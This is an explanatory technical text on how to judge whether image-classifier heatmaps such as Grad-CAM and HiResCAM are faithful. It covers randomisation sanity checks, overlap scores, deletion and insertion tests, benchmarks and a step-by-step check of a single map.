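Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM passes these tests but still highlights the dead zone of their masked network. Inception v3 is also poorly suited to revealing the averaging error, because it normally has global average pooling, which makes Grad-CAM's last-layer weights exact. Adebayo and colleagues offer the tests as a way to rule methods out, and say that passing them does not settle whether a method is sound.

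Ranking methods by how much their maps change is riskier still. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets a nearly perfect score when SSIM measures the change, because two unrelated noise maps have no covariance. They also found that the randomisation test disagreed with occlusion, which replaces parts of the picture with blur. Guided Backpropagation did badly under randomisation but ranked regions better than three gradient methods did under occlusion.

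Part of the explanation is that a correct map should sometimes stay the same when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no head on top of them can use that patch, whether its weights are trained or random. Binder and colleagues randomised the later layers of a VGG-16 and found that lake and grass stayed dark in the maps. The two-cell HiResCAM map stays the same for a similar reason.

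The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these pictures.

### Overlap with the object

Overlap scores compare the highlight with a person's outline of the object. The most common one, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area the two share by the total area they cover together.

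If a dog covers four cells and the model uses only the one over its face, a faithful map has an IoU of 1/4 with the dog's outline, while a map that wrongly spreads over the whole dog scores 1. If the model uses the grass instead, a faithful map scores 0. In the stacked pictures that Taimeskhanov and colleagues made for their masked network, a person outlining the animals would include the lower one, which is in the dead zone. A map that wrongly highlighted both animals could therefore score higher than one that correctly left the lower one dark.

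Draelos and Carin measured IoU on the PASCAL VOC validation photographs, which have 2,148 hand-drawn outlines. They turned each heatmap into a yes-or-no mask with a brightness threshold, choosing the best threshold for each method, class and network. They used their two modified networks, on which HiResCAM's maps exactly match the locations the network used.

| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
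| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8 | 29.1 |
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4 | 28.9 |

Grad-CAM, the less faithful method, had the higher overlap on both networks. Its lead on DenseNet-121 was small, and which method scored higher varied between classes. On that network, HiResCAM scored 31.4% for birds and Grad-CAM 25.4%, but for sofas Grad-CAM scored 32.0% and HiResCAM 26.3%.

People judging the pictures by eye also tended to prefer Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet-34 variant without saying which method had made each map. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, for a total of 3,750 answers from 42 people. They more often called Grad-CAM's highlight smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the object in 18. For sofas, 80% of answers called Grad-CAM more focused and 13% chose HiResCAM. For potted plants,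 40% chose Grad-CAM and 45% chose HiResCAM.

Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM gains overlap with the object because it spreads highlights beyond the places the model used, which often covers more of the object. This spreading is useful for outlining objects but misleading in an explanation. Their separate distance measurement is not independent evidence for HiResCAM, because HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition.

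The chest CT example shows how an overlap score can be right by luck. The network, AxialNet, comes from work on 36,316 scans labelled with 83 abnormalities. A score based on the lungs' outline would correctly be higher for HiResCAM's map, which highlights the lungs, than for Grad-CAM's, which highlights the heart and body wall, but only because the network had used the lungs. If a network had learned to predict a lung finding from the heart, the correct map would score poorly, which would hide a dangerous fault.

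Overlap is more useful for judging a model once the map is known to be faithful. Draelos and Carin interpret HiResCAM's low overlap scores as a sign that their networks made some use of background and related objects. They also argue that only a mathematical proof can establish that a method is faithful. That is reasonable, but experiments with dead zones and disconnected image grids can still show that a method is unfaithful.

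### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object to scoring a map by its overlap with an object's outline, because a classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a correct map would then score lower. They propose two tests that need no outline. Deletion removes pixels in order of their brightness on the map, brightest first, and records the class probability as it goes. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

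Unlike overlap, both tests measure the model's response. But each reduces the whole ranking to one number, which can hide a false highlight. The masked VGG-16's picture has three regions: the upper part, the middle band that can affect the score but that HiResCAM cannot highlight, and the dead zone. In an invented case, the class probability starts at 0.9. Removing the upper part lowers it by 0.3, removing the band lowers it by 0.5, and removing the dead zone does not change it.

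| Order of removal | Probability at each stage | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM: band, dead zone, upper part | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.45 |
| HiResCAM: upper part, band, dead zone | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| HiResCAM: upper part, dead zone, band | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.55 |

HiResCAM leaves the band and the dead zone equally blank, so their relative order is arbitrary, and HiResCAM's average score over the two orders is 0.49. Grad-CAM gets the better score, 0.45, even though it ranks a region with no influence above one that the model uses.

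The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Suppose a score is 2 times the brightness of the first pixel plus 4 times the brightness of the second, and their brightnesses are 0.8 and 0.5. Painting the first pixel black lowers the score by 1.6, and painting the second black lowers it by 2.0, so the second seems more important. If the replacement is mid-grey, with brightness 0.5, the score falls by 0.6 for the first pixel and doesn't change for the second, so the second seems irrelevant, but only because it was already that grey.

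A fill can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region restored on a plain canvas for a balloon. They use blur in insertion tests to avoid sharp edges, but a constant colour in deletion tests, because a good classifier can often infer the content of small blurred areas from their surroundings.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed substantially with the fill used to replace deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from stages when the picture was still very unlike a natural photograph. None of the common fills they tried both removed the information and kept the picture natural. For most of them, the network assigned a class with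 high confidence to a picture containing only the fill.

### A trial on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The dataset had 1,022 scans of single breasts, including 116 test scans. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a black value far below anything in the scans, a white value far above, or the lowest intensity in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer and so needs no replacement colour. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for the two best methods, HiResCAM and a random order. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers.

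| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, every method scored about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. Blacking out patches probably ruined the prediction regardless of which ones were removed first. Attention masking separated the methods much better, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled choice.

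Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM under all four, and also on insertion with attention masking, 0.637 to 0.583. This doesn't contradict HiResCAM's guarantee, because the guarantee concerns the cells that the head uses and the test removes pixels. Grad-CAM may have done better because leakage between patches makes a token's exact weight a poor guide to the patch beneath it, or because Grad-CAM's averaging smoothed noisy gradients. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It covers one transformer and one task, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, though even a weak classifier's answers have a true explanation.

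Studies of new classifiers often use such scores to choose a heatmap. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) keeps only the highlighted region visible and measures the average drop in confidence, which was 54% for Grad-CAM and 97% for the tighter Grad-CAM++. The paper concludes that the broader Grad-CAM maps describe the network more accurately. That may be true, and the deletion and insertion scores also favoured Grad-CAM. But average drop favours broad maps whether or not they are accurate, because a map that highlights the whole image hides nothing and so causes no drop in confidence. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on plant diseases, supports Grad-CAM with the same kind of scores and a randomisation test. Neither paper's checks include a region that the model cannot use.

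*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. A map made this way should score well on those curves, so a good score is weaker evidence for it than for a map made without them.

### When localisation improves and faithfulness doesn't

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, October 2026) compares overlap with removal tests on brain tumours. It uses 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients and keeps all of a patient's slices in one of five test groups. It compares two ResNet-50 models, one trained normally and one trained with an extra term that encouraged its Grad-CAM map to move with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. Neither model was trained on the tumour outlines.

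| Measure | Ordinary training | Extra term | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Extra term |
| Share of brightness inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Extra term |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Extra term |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary |
| Removal by region (IROF) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

The extra term put more of the highlight on the tumour, but the three removal tests gave conflicting results on whether the maps had become more faithful. For meningiomas alone, insertion and deletion also conflicted, but in the opposite direction. The differences are small compared with the variation between test groups, and the study used one random seed.

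The maps came from the last stage of a ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM's weights are normally exact, so channel averaging can't account for the disagreement. On pituitary tumours, both models were more than 94% accurate, although the brightest point fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. Overlap alone can't establish whether the highlight is misplaced or the model used other tissue, because tissue outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour type in this dataset.

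### Pictures with known evidence

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (May 2026) built a benchmark in which the right answer is supposed to be known. Each picture has a filled or empty circle, square or triangle on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test backgrounds don't appear in training, so a background gives no clue to the class. The four networks they trained reached about 99% accuracy.

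Domeniconi and colleagues tested the scores by treating the shape's pixels as the correct map. They ran ten heatmap methods, measured how closely each map matched the shape, and checked how well each score reflected that match. Average drop reflected it least. In a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a nearly uniform grey map did about as well on average drop as real heatmaps.

ROAD, a removal test that blends the removed pixels into their surroundings, did better. It compares removing the brightest pixels first with removing the dimmest first. The paper's own score, ARCC, did best on the shapes. It combines ROAD with two other terms, one favouring small highlights and the other favouring maps that stay similar when the method runs again on the picture masked by the first map. That last term could favour a spurious highlight. If Grad-CAM highlights an animal in a dead zone, the mask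 leaves the animal visible, and Grad-CAM can highlight it again.

The benchmark is valid only if the networks use nothing but the shape. Uninformative backgrounds and high accuracy make this plausible, but a round face in the crowd may still add a little to the score for "circle", and a faithful map would then show it. The benchmark also counts every pixel of the shape as evidence. If a network uses only a quarter of the shape's pixels, a map that evenly highlights exactly those pixels has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the benchmark's ground truth. A less faithful map that evenly covers the whole shape plus an equal area of background scores higher, at 0.71.

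A test can avoid these assumptions by using a model built so that part of the image cannot affect its prediction. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, did this with networks that predict directions. Each network processed the two halves of an image in separate branches. One half determined the direction of an output arrow, and the other determined only its length, which a fixed final step discarded. Standard attribution methods still gave up to 72% of the total attribution to the half that could not affect the prediction.

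### Checking a particular map

Suppose that Grad-CAM highlights the water beside a boat. No single check can establish why, but four steps narrow it down.

The first step is to inspect the model's head. If the map comes from the layer that feeds global average pooling, Grad-CAM's weights are exact and HiResCAM must produce the same map. The water's cells then count towards the score, but it is still unclear whether their content came from the water or the boat. If the two maps differ at that layer, there is probably a mistake in the software or the choice of layer. With any other head, or at an earlier layer, comparing the two maps is informative.

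The second step is to compute Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the same layer and compare their cell values before clipping and rescaling. If the water is bright in Grad-CAM but zero or negative in HiResCAM, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients produced the highlight. If the water is bright in both, slightly increasing the active features in those cells would, on balance, raise the score, but those features may still carry information from the boat.

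The next step is to replace the water and record the boat's score before softmax, since a probability also depends on the other classes. The test needs at least two fills, such as grey and realistic sand, and an equally large dim region to replace for comparison. If the score falls by 3 for the water and by 0.2 for a patch of sky, the water mattered under those replacements. If it falls by 0.2 for both, there is little evidence that the model relied on the water.

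The final check is to restore the water, remove the boat, and compute the map for "boat" again. The comparison needs unscaled values, because rescaling would make even a faint remnant look bright. If the water goes dark in the map, its cells probably depended on the boat. If it stays bright and replacing it still lowers the score, the model probably relies on water as context.

| Water in HiResCAM | Score when the water is replaced | Water in HiResCAM without the boat | Likely explanation |
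|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Barely changes | Either | Averaging lit up cells that the head uses little or not at all |
| Bright | Barely changes | Dark | Leakage from the boat |
| Bright | Falls | Bright | Context reliance |
| Bright | Falls | Dark | Water counts only together with the boat, or leakage and context reliance both occur |
| Dark | Falls | Either | Water affects the score through neighbouring cells, or the head is saturated |
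| Bright | Barely changes | Bright | Other evidence makes up for the water, or a fill resembles evidence |

Removing the boat needs as much care as removing the water. A grey cover can itself look like evidence, as in Karjauv's photograph of the spider's web, while blur may leave some of the boat visible. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested networks that search for similar objects and found that they could still detect the coarse layout of a heavily blurred background. The two strongest networks kept 9 to 12 percentage points more of their performance with blur than with grey. A blurred boat could also keep leaking into the water's cells, and that leakage could be mistaken for context reliance. It is therefore safer to repeat the last step once with a grey cover and once with generated open water.
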